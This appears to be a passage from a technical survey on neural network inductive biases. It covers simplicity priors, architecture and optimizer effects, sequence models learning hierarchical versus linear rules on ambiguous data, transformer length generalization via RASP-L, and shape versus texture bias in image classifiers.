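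With small weights, the network is in what physicists call an ordered regime, where each layer makes different inputs more alike. With large weights, it is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The 2023 preprint proves that, in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight size, every function becomes equally probable. Such a network would never learn anything, like the learner in the last column of the emerald table.

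The main experiments used ten layers of 40 units and the same seven on/off inputs. At σ_w = 1, the prior was almost identical to that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the preference for simplicity was weaker, but Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

Even a factor of 10²⁵ was too small to offset the number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability, which is roughly what the sample at σ_w = 1 showed. If the penalty is slightly weaker, at 2^(−0.9K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.1K). Functions of complexity 120 are then together 1,024 times as probable as functions of complexity 20, even though each complex function is still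 much less probable than each simple one. The same arithmetic applies to goals, since a goal's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the functions that implement it.

To see how this affected learning, the researchers chose a target function, trained the network on a random 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it got them all right, and tested it on the other 64. They did this 1,000 times for each target. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 examples, and a learner that picked one at random would get half of the test wrong on average.

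On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than the one with σ_w = 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. The function learned most often at σ_w = 1 was typically simpler than the target, while the network at σ_w = 8 usually learned a more complex one. A strong preference for simplicity can therefore lead to the wrong rule. If the intended rule is complicated, the standard network (σ_w = 1) tends to err by learning a simpler one.

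In another test they trained on 100 of the 128 combinations, which leaves 2²⁸ functions, or about 270 million, that fit the training data. Two networks with the same layers and activation function learned functions that hardly overlapped in complexity. In 10,000 samples, the network with σ_w = 8 never learned a function with a complexity below about 70, and the one with σ_w = 1 never learned one above about 70. On this scale the constant functions score 7, and the highest score in 100 million random strings was 179.

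Mingard and colleagues then predicted the results of training from the prior. If a function is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, the chance that it fits m random training examples is about (1 − ε)^m. For m = 64, that is 27 percent for a function that is wrong on 2 percent of inputs, and 0.1 percent for one that is wrong on 10 percent. They averaged this chance over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity and multiplied the result by P(K), the total prior probability of that level:

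P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m.

The first factor comes from random networks that have seen no data. The second comes from the target and the size of the training set, and is the same for any network. Their product closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, at both weight sizes and several training set sizes. Using either one or fifty functions per level made little difference.

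This is unusually good evidence that a prior measured before training carries over into what a network learns. But the formula predicts only how complex the learned function will be, so it cannot predict which of two equally complex rules the network will follow.

The same pattern appeared in fully connected networks trained on images. For both handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), larger starting weights and more layers led to more errors on new images. When the researchers gave a quarter or half of the training digits random labels, which makes the target more complex, the standard network lost much of its advantage. They couldn't repeat the full prediction because there are too many possible functions on images.

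The paper treats the prior as a property of the architecture, but these experiments varied the size of the starting weights, which is part of initialization. The effect on the prior depends on the activation function, which is part of the architecture. Changing the weight size has a large effect with tanh and almost none with ReLU.

### Which parts of a network set the bias

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared architectures directly in *Neural Redshift*. They gave random networks two continuous inputs and computed the output at every point of a grid, which turns each function into a greyscale picture. The picture is smooth if the function is simple and looks like static if it is complex. They scored the pictures by how much fine detail they contained, by the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce them, and by how well they compressed. The three scores agreed closely.

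| Component | Effect on the functions of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Simple at any depth and weight size |
| Smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU | Simple, but slightly less so with more depth or larger weights |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian activations | Much more complex with more depth or larger weights |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Simple for every activation function, at any depth |
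| Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does | More complex |
| Width | No effect |

Not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues built one without it by fixing the first layer so that all levels of detail were equally likely. This network can be trained like any other, but it was practically useless for learning. They suggest that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalization became popular partly because they produce a bias that suits real data.

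The findings partly carried over to transformers. The researchers used GPT-2, an early language model, with random, untrained weights to generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made them more repetitive, while tanh or sine made them less so. These results come from untrained models, and a language model's preferences may be quite different after training on a large amount of text.

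To test trained networks, the researchers used a task whose intended rule is jagged. The network received a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to decide whether their sum, divided by M, left a remainder in the lower half of the possible range. The smaller M is, the more often the answer flips as the sum grows. A ReLU network generalized when M was 10. When M was 7 or 4, it could still learn every training example but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers multiplied the signal entering each activation by a suitable constant, which had to be larger for the harder versions. Other activation functions failed whatever the constant, so matching the task's level of complexity isn't enough for a network to generalize.

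A second experiment more closely resembles a choice between goals. Each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and the correct answer was a number that rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour. "Read the digit" and "read the colour" therefore both fit the data. The researchers then tested the networks on images where only one of the two predicted the answer. With a small constant in front of tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the networks relied on the colour. Their accuracy on the digit was highest with a medium constant and fell again with a large one.

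The ambiguous data stayed the same throughout, so this result supports the weak reading of "the architecture decides", that a change to the network alone can change which rule it learns. That control is limited, because the constant shifts the preferred level of complexity, which favours the digit only because reading a digit happens to be more complex than reading a colour.

Teney and colleagues tested whether some networks learn complex functions merely because they start from complex ones. They took a network with a preference for simple functions and began training from weights that computed a complex function. Training did not lead it to a complex solution. They argue that the architecture makes simple functions common throughout weight space, which affects both the random starting point and where training ends.

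### Tasks that call for a weaker bias

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for better activation functions instead of choosing from a list. They represented each activation function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function so that the trained network did better on held-out data.

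For image classification, the search gained very little. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a curve much like the widely used GELU. When the network had to output a digit's value as a number on a continuous scale instead of choosing among ten classes, learned activations gave clearly higher accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, where ordinary networks usually do worse than decision trees, learned activations closed the gap. Simple functions still worked better on some of these datasets, and complex ones on others. When the task was to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 27, learned activations made training about ten times as fast.

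Teney and colleagues also trained networks on collages that paired an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was at chance (10 percent) when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function optimized for the photographs, the network used them much more, although the training images were the same.

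But the researchers found this activation function by using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. The information that broke the tie therefore came from data, though it reached the network through the choice of architecture rather than through the training set. Without such images, a designer would have no obvious way to know which activation function leads to the intended rule. The effect also weakened over time, and with enough further training the network went back to relying mainly on the simpler half.

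### How much the optimizer adds

A measured prior is useful only if training finds functions about as often as random drawing would. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues reported close agreement between the two for fully connected, convolutional and LSTM networks, using images of digits and clothing and film reviews. In both training and random drawing, a tiny fraction of the possible functions had most of the probability. Drawing random weights until some fit the training data is infeasible for networks of this size, so Mingard and colleagues calculated the random-drawing probabilities with a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

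Gradient descent could not make up for the weak prior in the chaotic network. Teney and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues searched for weights without gradients and got networks that generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent. The result held when Teney's group changed the error measure, but not when they used their network without a simplicity bias. The good generalization therefore came from the network's design rather than the search method.

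Mingard and colleagues claim to explain why networks generalize at all, but not what makes one good network better than another. The case for the optimizer is stronger on the second question. They suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds. One likely reason is feature learning, in which a network builds new internal descriptions of its inputs as it trains. Infinitely wide networks don't do this in the standard theory, so the formula behind the comparison leaves it out.

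Random drawing can favour a rule that generalizes over a table of memorized answers by dozens of orders of magnitude, and no ordinary optimizer will reverse that. The gap between two goals that fit the training data is usually much smaller, so the optimizer may reverse it. Suppose random drawing favours the corner over the cheese by 3 to 1, and the optimizer makes cheese-following four times as likely relative to corner-following. The network will then favour the cheese by 4 to 3. On a plot of probabilities that covers ten orders of magnitude, a factor of four is barely visible as scatter around the line. Close agreement on such a plot is therefore compatible with the experiments described earlier, in which Adam and gradient descent learned different boundaries from the same points.

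### From truth tables to goals

Sampling works only for very small problems. Ten billion draws will probably miss a function whose probability is one in a trillion, and adding one on/off input squares the number of possible functions. With images, researchers record only the labels a network gives to a fixed set of perhaps 1,000 pictures, so they don't measure how it would treat a new kind of picture.

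The experimenter also chooses the measure of complexity. Lempel–Ziv scores depend on the order of the input combinations in the string. Mingard and colleagues defend the usual order by arguing that a stranger one would take more bits to describe. Their argument is reasonable, but it is the same appeal to a natural choice of language that failed to settle the argument about reference machines.

Even when the inputs are listed in the usual order, the score can fail to show which functions are hard for a network. With five inputs, the string 0011 repeated eight times describes a function that copies the fourth input, and 1001 repeated eight times describes one that outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal. Both strings compress well, but the second function never came up in 100 million random draws, and a network trained on half of its 32 cases did not generalize well. The network did worse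 than guessing on parity. With seven inputs and 100 training examples, it learned both the second function and parity, so a low prior probability makes a rule harder to learn but not impossible.

Knowing that a network generally prefers simple functions may be of little help in predicting which goal it learns, as the mouse example shows. Suppose the network has seven on/off inputs. The first gives the side the cheese is on, the second gives the side the corner is on, and the other five are irrelevant. The first two always agree in training, which leaves 64 possible cases, and "copy the first input" and "copy the second input" both fit all of them. In a fully connected network whose weights all come from the same distribution, the inputs are interchangeable, so these two functions have the same prior probability, however strong the bias towards simplicity is. A compression score can still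 rate the first function as simpler, because its outputs for all 128 inputs, listed in order, are 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, while the second function's outputs switch every 32 digits.

In a picture of a maze, the two goals are no longer interchangeable, because the corner is always in the same place, while the network has to recognize the cheese by its shape wherever it appears. The prior may then favour one goal, perhaps strongly. Measuring this by sampling would require adding up the probabilities of all the functions that pursue each goal, over more pictures than anyone could list. The experiments with coloured digits and collages avoid this problem by training networks on data that fit two known rules and then testing them on cases where the rules disagree.

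## Sequence models given examples that fit two rules

Linguists studied a problem of this kind long before anyone tested it on neural networks. English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving a helping verb to the front, so "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" They could be moving the first helping verb in the sentence or the one that belongs to the main verb. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences for which these two rules give different results, yet all of them learn the second rule. He concluded that people are born preferring rules based on sentence structure to rules based on word order.

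McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave neural networks the same problem. In every training question, the main helping verb was also the first one. Both rules therefore turn "The newts do see my yak who does fly" into "Do the newts see my yak who does fly?" In the test sentences, the extra clause came before the main helping verb, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main helping verb gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first one gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", so the first word of the answer shows which rule a network follows.

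Researchers call the main-verb rule hierarchical and the first-verb rule linear. Neither rule is a goal, but a network's choice between them has the same form as the mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner. The experiment also takes little enough compute to repeat with hundreds of networks.

### Which architectures followed the hierarchical rule

McCoy and colleagues mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update a running summary. They compared the simple recurrent network (SRN), the LSTM and the GRU, which is similar to the LSTM. Some versions also had attention, which lets a network use information from every word of the input while it produces the question. Location-based attention selects positions in the input without using the content at those positions, while content-based attention uses that content to make the selection.

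They also built a network that combines words in the order given by a sentence's grammatical tree, and gave it the correct tree for each sentence. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, tested whether any preference for one rule held beyond the first task. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject, "zebra", and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun, "yaks". The table gives the median share, over 100 runs, of test sentences on which each network followed the hierarchical rule.

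| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| SRN, content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, content-based attention | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM, with or without attention | 1–5% | 0–4% |
| Tree-based network with correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The question results support the weak reading of "the architecture decides". With location-based attention, replacing an LSTM with a GRU raised the median from 5 to 78 percent. McCoy and colleagues traced part of this difference to a single formula. A GRU keeps the numbers in its summary between −1 and 1, while some of the numbers in an LSTM's summary can grow without limit. Adding such a limit to the LSTM raised its median to 43 percent, and removing it from the GRU lowered the median to 54 percent. A number that can keep growing can serve as a counter, and counting words makes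 it easier to find the first helping verb.

But the GRU's preference did not carry over to the second task, where every network without trees followed the nearest noun. Only the tree-based network had a consistent hierarchical preference, and it needed the correct trees. With trees that always branched to the right, its scores dropped to 5 and 7 percent. Individual runs also varied widely around the medians. On questions, runs of the SRN with content-based attention scored from 17 to 90 percent.

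When the training set included examples that fit only one rule, even the tree-based network learned whichever rule those examples supported, as did an ordinary GRU. On questions, both networks scored 100 percent on either rule.

### Measuring preference by description length

A network may lean towards a rule without following it perfectly. To measure such leanings, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, used a different version of the code in which Alice sends labels to Bob. Both start with the same untrained network and train it on the ambiguous examples. Alice then sends the answers that one rule gives to new inputs, and after each batch both retrain their networks on everything sent so far. The cost is

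L = −Σ log p(next answer | input, answers so far),

leaving out a constant for the first batch. If the network already expects the rule's answers, or soon comes to expect them, L is small. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

One of their tasks had only four training examples, such as "aaaabaaaa" with the answer "b". The answer is both the middle symbol and the fifth symbol, which are different symbols in strings of other lengths. Choosing the middle one counts as hierarchical because the strings are nested around it. Each network had 100 runs.

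| Network | Runs that always gave the middle symbol | Runs that always gave the fifth | L for middle | L for fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.8 | 35.0 |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% | 26.3 | 57.2 |
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% | 31.0 | 61.8 |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 100% | 202.6 | 0.0 |

The convolutional network, which slides small filters along its input, always learned the opposite rule from the others. All four networks had the same examples, optimizer and number of training steps, so this is strong evidence for the weak reading. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layers, though, because the convolutional network learned its own code for each position in the string, while the transformer used a fixed code made of sine waves. A learned code for "fifth" may make the linear rule easy to learn.

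Another task tested the restricted version of the strong reading, on which an architecture leads to the same goal for every dataset that leaves two goals tied. The only training example was a string of n a's, with 2n b's as the answer, so a network could have learned to double the length or to add n to it. Among LSTMs without attention, 95 percent learned to add 10 when n was 10, but 94 percent learned to double when n was 20. Both examples fit both rules exactly, so the restricted version is false for this LSTM. Transformers and convolutional networks behaved more consistently, nearly always ignoring the new input and repeating the memorized answer at every length tried.

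No architecture favoured structural rules in general, either. In a fourth task, networks learned a code word for each of 40 symbols and saw 36 examples in which "thrice" before a symbol meant writing its code word three times. The transformer, which had favoured the hierarchical rule on nested strings, favoured ignoring "thrice" for the remaining symbols (6 nats against 148). The convolutional network applied "thrice" correctly in 75 percent of runs. The transformer's preference reversed when Kharitonov and Chaabouni used 256 numbers instead of 16 to represent each symbol, but such reversals occurred in only 3 of the 136 settings they tried.

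The LSTM results conflict with those of McCoy and colleagues, whose LSTMs followed the linear rule. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference to dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network at each step. They used a dropout rate of 50%, while McCoy and colleagues used 10%. Without dropout, Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTMs had no significant preference on the nested strings. The preference may therefore come from the dropout setting rather than the architecture.

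They also conclude that networks tend to follow the rule with the shorter description. But they calculated the description length by training the same network on the rule's answers, so this length measures the preference without explaining it.

### Training time and training objective

Several early studies reported that transformers follow the linear rule on questions and tense. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that those studies had stopped training too soon. Their transformers got familiar sentences right early on but kept improving on the test sentences long after that. Average test accuracy over seeds reached 80 percent, compared with less than 20 percent in earlier work, and several runs were nearly perfect. The training data stayed the same throughout, so a comparison of two architectures can give different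 results depending on when training stops.

Depth also affected whether transformers learned structure. Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers, and those of intermediate depth succeeded most often.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found an even larger effect from the training objective, meaning what the network has to predict. In language modelling, the network predicts every word of the statement and then of the question, whereas in sequence-to-sequence training, which McCoy and colleagues used, it predicts only the question. Of five objectives, language modelling was the only one that led transformers to the hierarchical rule on all five tasks, although the average on English questions was only about 75 percent. A GRU also followed the hierarchical rule on questions when trained as a language model, but not when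 trained from sequence to sequence.

This is close to a direct comparison of the effects of architecture and training. For the other four objectives, Ahuja and colleagues varied the number of layers from 2 to 16, the attention heads per layer from 2 to 32, and the size of the word codes from 64 to 1,024. None of these changes raised the average on questions to the level reached with language modelling. The best network, which had 12 layers, reached 60 percent. However, they compared only different sizes of one kind of network, and McCoy and colleagues' tree-based network reached 99 percent with the supposedly worse objective.

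Their explanation is that a language model has to account for whole sentences, and a hierarchical grammar does this more simply. To test it, they wrote hierarchical and linear grammars for a simple verb-agreement task and scored each by its fit to the data and its number of parts. They took the scoring rule from earlier work on how children learn language, so they had not chosen it to suit transformers. On a set of 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fit slightly better, by 23 log units, but the hierarchical grammar was simpler by 252, so it scored better overall. A transformer trained on these sentences followed the hierarchical rule. With only 12 sentence types, a crude grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other scored best, and the transformer did not clearly favor either rule.

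Two datasets are weak evidence for a general law, but this was a genuine prediction. The grammars' scores depend on the data and would be the same for a GRU or any other network, so the prediction can't explain why architectures differ.

Ahuja and colleagues also found that a network can contain more than one rule. They took a partly trained transformer that followed the hierarchical rule on 30 percent of test sentences and switched off selected attention heads, leaving all other weights unchanged. Switching off one set of heads left a smaller network that always followed the hierarchical rule, while switching off another set left one that never did. Both smaller networks persisted for most of training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a smaller network that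 followed the linear rule. If goals work the same way, a model that acts on one goal may still contain the parts for acting on another.

### Sentences that only have to be copied

In the question task, training also includes copying statements unchanged. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied only these copied statements, keeping the questions ambiguous and using the same transformer design and 50 seeds throughout. When the copied statements had no clause between subject and verb, or when there was no copying, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied statement had such a clause ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), most runs learned it. Word order alone is a poor guide for predicting "does" in that sentence, because the network has to connect it with "unicorn" across the clause.

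So the data determined which rule the network learned, even though no question in it separated the two. This also counts against the restricted strong reading for transformers. The copied sentences alone are not enough, since McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks also copied statements with such clauses and still mostly followed the linear rule. Copied sentences may have this effect only when combined with language modelling, where the network must also predict the statement.

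When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some runs settled on one rule and applied it to every test sentence, while others swung back and forth throughout training, though all were perfect on familiar sentences. When the copied statements had fewer than five sentence structures, networks memorized how to treat each structure. With 5 to 20 structures they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on a general rule. Qin and colleagues conclude that variety determines whether a network learns a general rule, and complex sentences determine which rule it learns.

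### Brackets, layers and weight decay

An experiment by Li and colleagues on strings of brackets shows how the parts of an architecture can interact with training. A network could learn a counting rule, which accepts any string with equally many opening and closing brackets, or a nesting rule, which also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The test strings, such as "())(", satisfy only the counting rule. Of the 66 transformers that followed the counting rule perfectly, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. No one-layer transformer learned the nesting rule. Two-layer transformers tended towards it, and three-layer ones varied widely.

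Weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers, but made the nesting rule more common in networks with two. If weight decay favours whichever rule is simpler for the network, then adding a layer can change which rule is simpler. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 classified the test strings by the first bracket alone. They did not use this shortcut on the training data, where it would have failed. A network's behaviour out of distribution may therefore match neither of the rules the experimenter considered.

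Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, all of which were closer to the nesting rule than to the counting rule. The LSTMs had about 250,000 weights and the transformers had between 53,000 and 153,000, so the models differed in size as well as architecture.

### A programming language shaped like a transformer

These results describe what networks did, but they don't give a way to predict which rule is simple for a given architecture. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to do this for transformers. It started from RASP, an existing programming language whose operations imitate the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation changes each item in a sequence separately, and another gathers information from earlier items, as attention does. RASP doesn't allow loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The paper's restricted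 version, RASP-L, also forbids most arithmetic on positions. A program can check which of two positions comes first or move to the next one, but it can't halve a position to find the middle of a string. Each line of a RASP-L program translates into at most one transformer layer.

RASP-L thus serves as a reference machine for one architecture, the transformer. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably handle inputs longer than those in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere. As a simplified model, they suggest that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. Testing on longer inputs can then distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut, since the two can agree on all short strings and disagree on long ones.

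Copying shows how much the choice of language matters. Python can return any string unchanged with a single instruction, but RASP-L has a short program for copying only if no symbol repeats. To copy "a c d b", the program finds the last symbol it wrote in the original string and writes the one that follows. This fails for "a b a a b", because "a" is followed sometimes by "b" and sometimes by "a", so the program would have to keep track of positions instead. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, with no repeats, copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings contained only two symbols, repeated, transformers failed on strings longer than those in training.

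The other tasks divided the same way. Counting, sorting and finding the most common symbol have short RASP-L programs, and transformers generalized to longer inputs on all three. After training on counting sequences of up to 50 numbers, they were nearly perfect on sequences of 100. Addition and parity have no known short RASP-L program, and transformers did no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than in training. Transformers can't even fit the training data once parity strings are long enough, according to studies that Zhou and colleagues cite. One of these, by Delétang and others, compared architectures on tasks ranked by the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies formal languages by the memory needed to recognize them.

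The list of permitted operations may have been tailored to what transformers were already known to do easily. And when Zhou and colleagues found no short program for a task, they could not rule out that one exists. Their better evidence comes from changing the tasks. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from all the later digits, but a network that writes the answer backwards can work out each carry from the digit before. This shortens the RASP-L program. With letters added to mark matching digits, most networks trained on backwards sums of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers with the longest possible chain of carries. Networks that wrote the answer forwards failed on the same sums. Letting the network write down intermediate steps gave parity a short program too, and most runs then generalized. Intermediate steps made the results worse for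 finding the most common symbol, where they needed a longer program than the original task.

The training data still mattered. Forward addition does have a RASP-L program, though a long one, and networks learned to generalize on the task when the training sums included many long chains of carries.

The simplified model only partly explains the bracket results. The counting rule needs one comparison, between the total numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule needs a comparison at every position, then a check for whether closing brackets are ahead at any of them, which explains why one layer is not enough for nesting. But the counting program appears to be shorter and fits the training data equally well, so under the model two-layer transformers should have preferred it, and almost none did. Li and colleagues trained their networks to classify strings rather than to predict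 the next symbol, so the conjecture as Zhou and colleagues stated it does not cover them. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises a broader doubt by suggesting that large transformers with random weights start out mixing many computations together, so a short program may exist without being easy to learn.

Zhou and colleagues varied the tasks and kept the architecture fixed. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes an experiment that varied the architecture instead, comparing ordinary transformers with looped ones, which repeat their layers more often for longer inputs. Copying, parity and addition all have short programs if part of a program can repeat, and the looped networks generalized to longer inputs better than the ordinary ones. The looped networks were also trained differently, using the number of repetitions each input needed.

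### What the formal versions guarantee

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count earlier symbols and compare the counts. If a C-RASP program solves a task, an idealized learner will eventually generalize to all lengths. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this idealization as a series of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that converge on a single algorithm. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent would find that algorithm.

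It is harder to determine how long the training inputs must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a formula for this length for a restricted class of two-layer programs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no such formula is possible for C-RASP in general. Two programs can agree on every string up to some enormous length and then differ, and no algorithm can calculate how long the strings must be to expose every such difference between programs of a given size. A developer who has tested a model on all short inputs therefore has no general way to tell whether those inputs were long enough. For a weaker form of C-RASP, there is a limit on the required length, but it grows exponentially.

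Transformers often generalize after training on short strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) lists this as an open problem for the theory, but still calls C-RASP the best available predictor of which tasks transformers will generalize on. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) adds limits that depend on both the number and the length of the training strings, and shows that a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones. This would be expected if only the long strings distinguish between the candidate programs.

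### State-space models

Transformers can directly access every earlier item, while state-space models such as Mamba compress earlier items into a fixed-size summary. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this difference to predict which solution each family will favour when it learns from examples in its input, and experiments with trained models supported the prediction.

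*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) tested whether networks learn a general way to look up a word's parent in a tree or memorize particular pairs of words. Training included 80 percent of the possible pairs. Mamba generalized somewhat to the remaining pairs, but less well than attention. The gap between its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs was also unusually large, which suggests more memorization.

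The most carefully matched comparison found no clear difference. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) compared a transformer, a GRU and a state-space model with about 4.8 million weights each. All three were trained with the same data, optimizer and number of steps, and each was run with three seeds. The task could not separate the architectures because everything a network had to remember fitted into the fixed-size summary that the GRU and the state-space model rely on. Telling them apart would require a smaller summary or different training for those two networks.

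## Image models and how far different architectures agree

Because a photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, a network trained on such photographs could learn to name animals by shape, by texture or by both. These rules would give the same label for all but a few of the photographs. To tell the rules apart, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built test images that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

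Shape bias is the share of shape answers among answers that match either the shape or the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent, while four convolutional networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 percent. One of the four, ResNet-50, which has residual connections and became the standard network for later studies, scored 22.1 percent.

A network can classify many ImageNet photographs from texture alone. A version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches nine pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surfaces no longer predicted the label. The patch network's score fell to 10 percent, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81 percent. ResNet-50 therefore learned to prefer texture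 from one dataset and shape from the other, which refutes the strong claim that its architecture alone decides what it learns.

### Which changes move the shape bias

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tried milder changes than repainting, mostly in augmentation, the random alteration of training images before the network receives them. The standard alteration crops a photograph, sometimes to 8 percent of its area, which often cuts off the outline. ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 19.5 percent. Distorting colours, blurring, adding noise and cropping less raised it to 48.7 percent. Applying the alterations to more of the images raised it to 55.2 percent, and training three times as long raised it to 62.2 percent, although accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent.

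Changing the architecture had less effect. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention lowered the shape bias only from 23.2 to 20.2 percent. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases of 14.9, 20.3 and 36.7 percent.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the data matter most. Whether their figures support this depends on which change to the data one counts. They trained four convolutional networks with random crops and again with centre crops, a small crossed design of the kind the comparative reading requires.

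| Shape bias | Random crops | Centre crops |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |

Architecture accounts for about 78 percent of the variance in these eight figures, the crop for 20 percent, and the interaction between them for the remaining 2 percent. The figures don't separate out the effect of the seed. If the change of data had instead been the stronger set of alterations, and these had raised all four networks by the 35.7 points they added to ResNet-50, the data's share would have been about 89 percent.

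Blur and noise also make texture less predictive of the label. These experiments therefore change how well each rule fits the training data, so a large effect is unsurprising. They don't show what a network does when the rules continue to fit equally well.

Convolutional networks can learn shape. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

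### Vision transformers and the trouble with the test

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them by attention, so it can compare distant parts of the image from the first layer, which might make it rely more on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues tested a range of networks by removing one kind of information at a time. To remove local shape, they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the parts of an object but leaves its surface texture intact. The table gives the share of its original accuracy each network kept.

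| Network | Kind | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | Convolutional | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | Convolutional | 62% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 61% |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional | 24% |
| ViT | Transformer | 64% |
| Swin | Transformer | 71% |
| CLIP's ViT, trained with captions | Transformer | 76% |
| People | | 76% |

A better training recipe improved ResNet-50 by 34 points, leaving it only two points behind the plain vision transformer. But EfficientNet still depended heavily on local shape, so Burgert and colleagues allow that architecture may matter too. Their comparison can't show how much, because they downloaded every network except the basic ResNet-50 already trained, and the networks differ in both training recipe and architecture. In a better-controlled test, they trained one ResNet-50 design from scratch on other kinds of images. Networks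 trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial images depended more on texture.

When Burgert and colleagues blurred away texture instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a strong texture bias. They attribute the apparent bias to the original test images, in which the texture covers the background as well as the object. Two earlier studies varied that background, and their results suggest that a model's measured shape bias depends partly on the test images. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the strength of the textured background. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), every model's shape bias rose as the background faded, and one ResNet-50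 reached nearly 100 percent once the background was gone.

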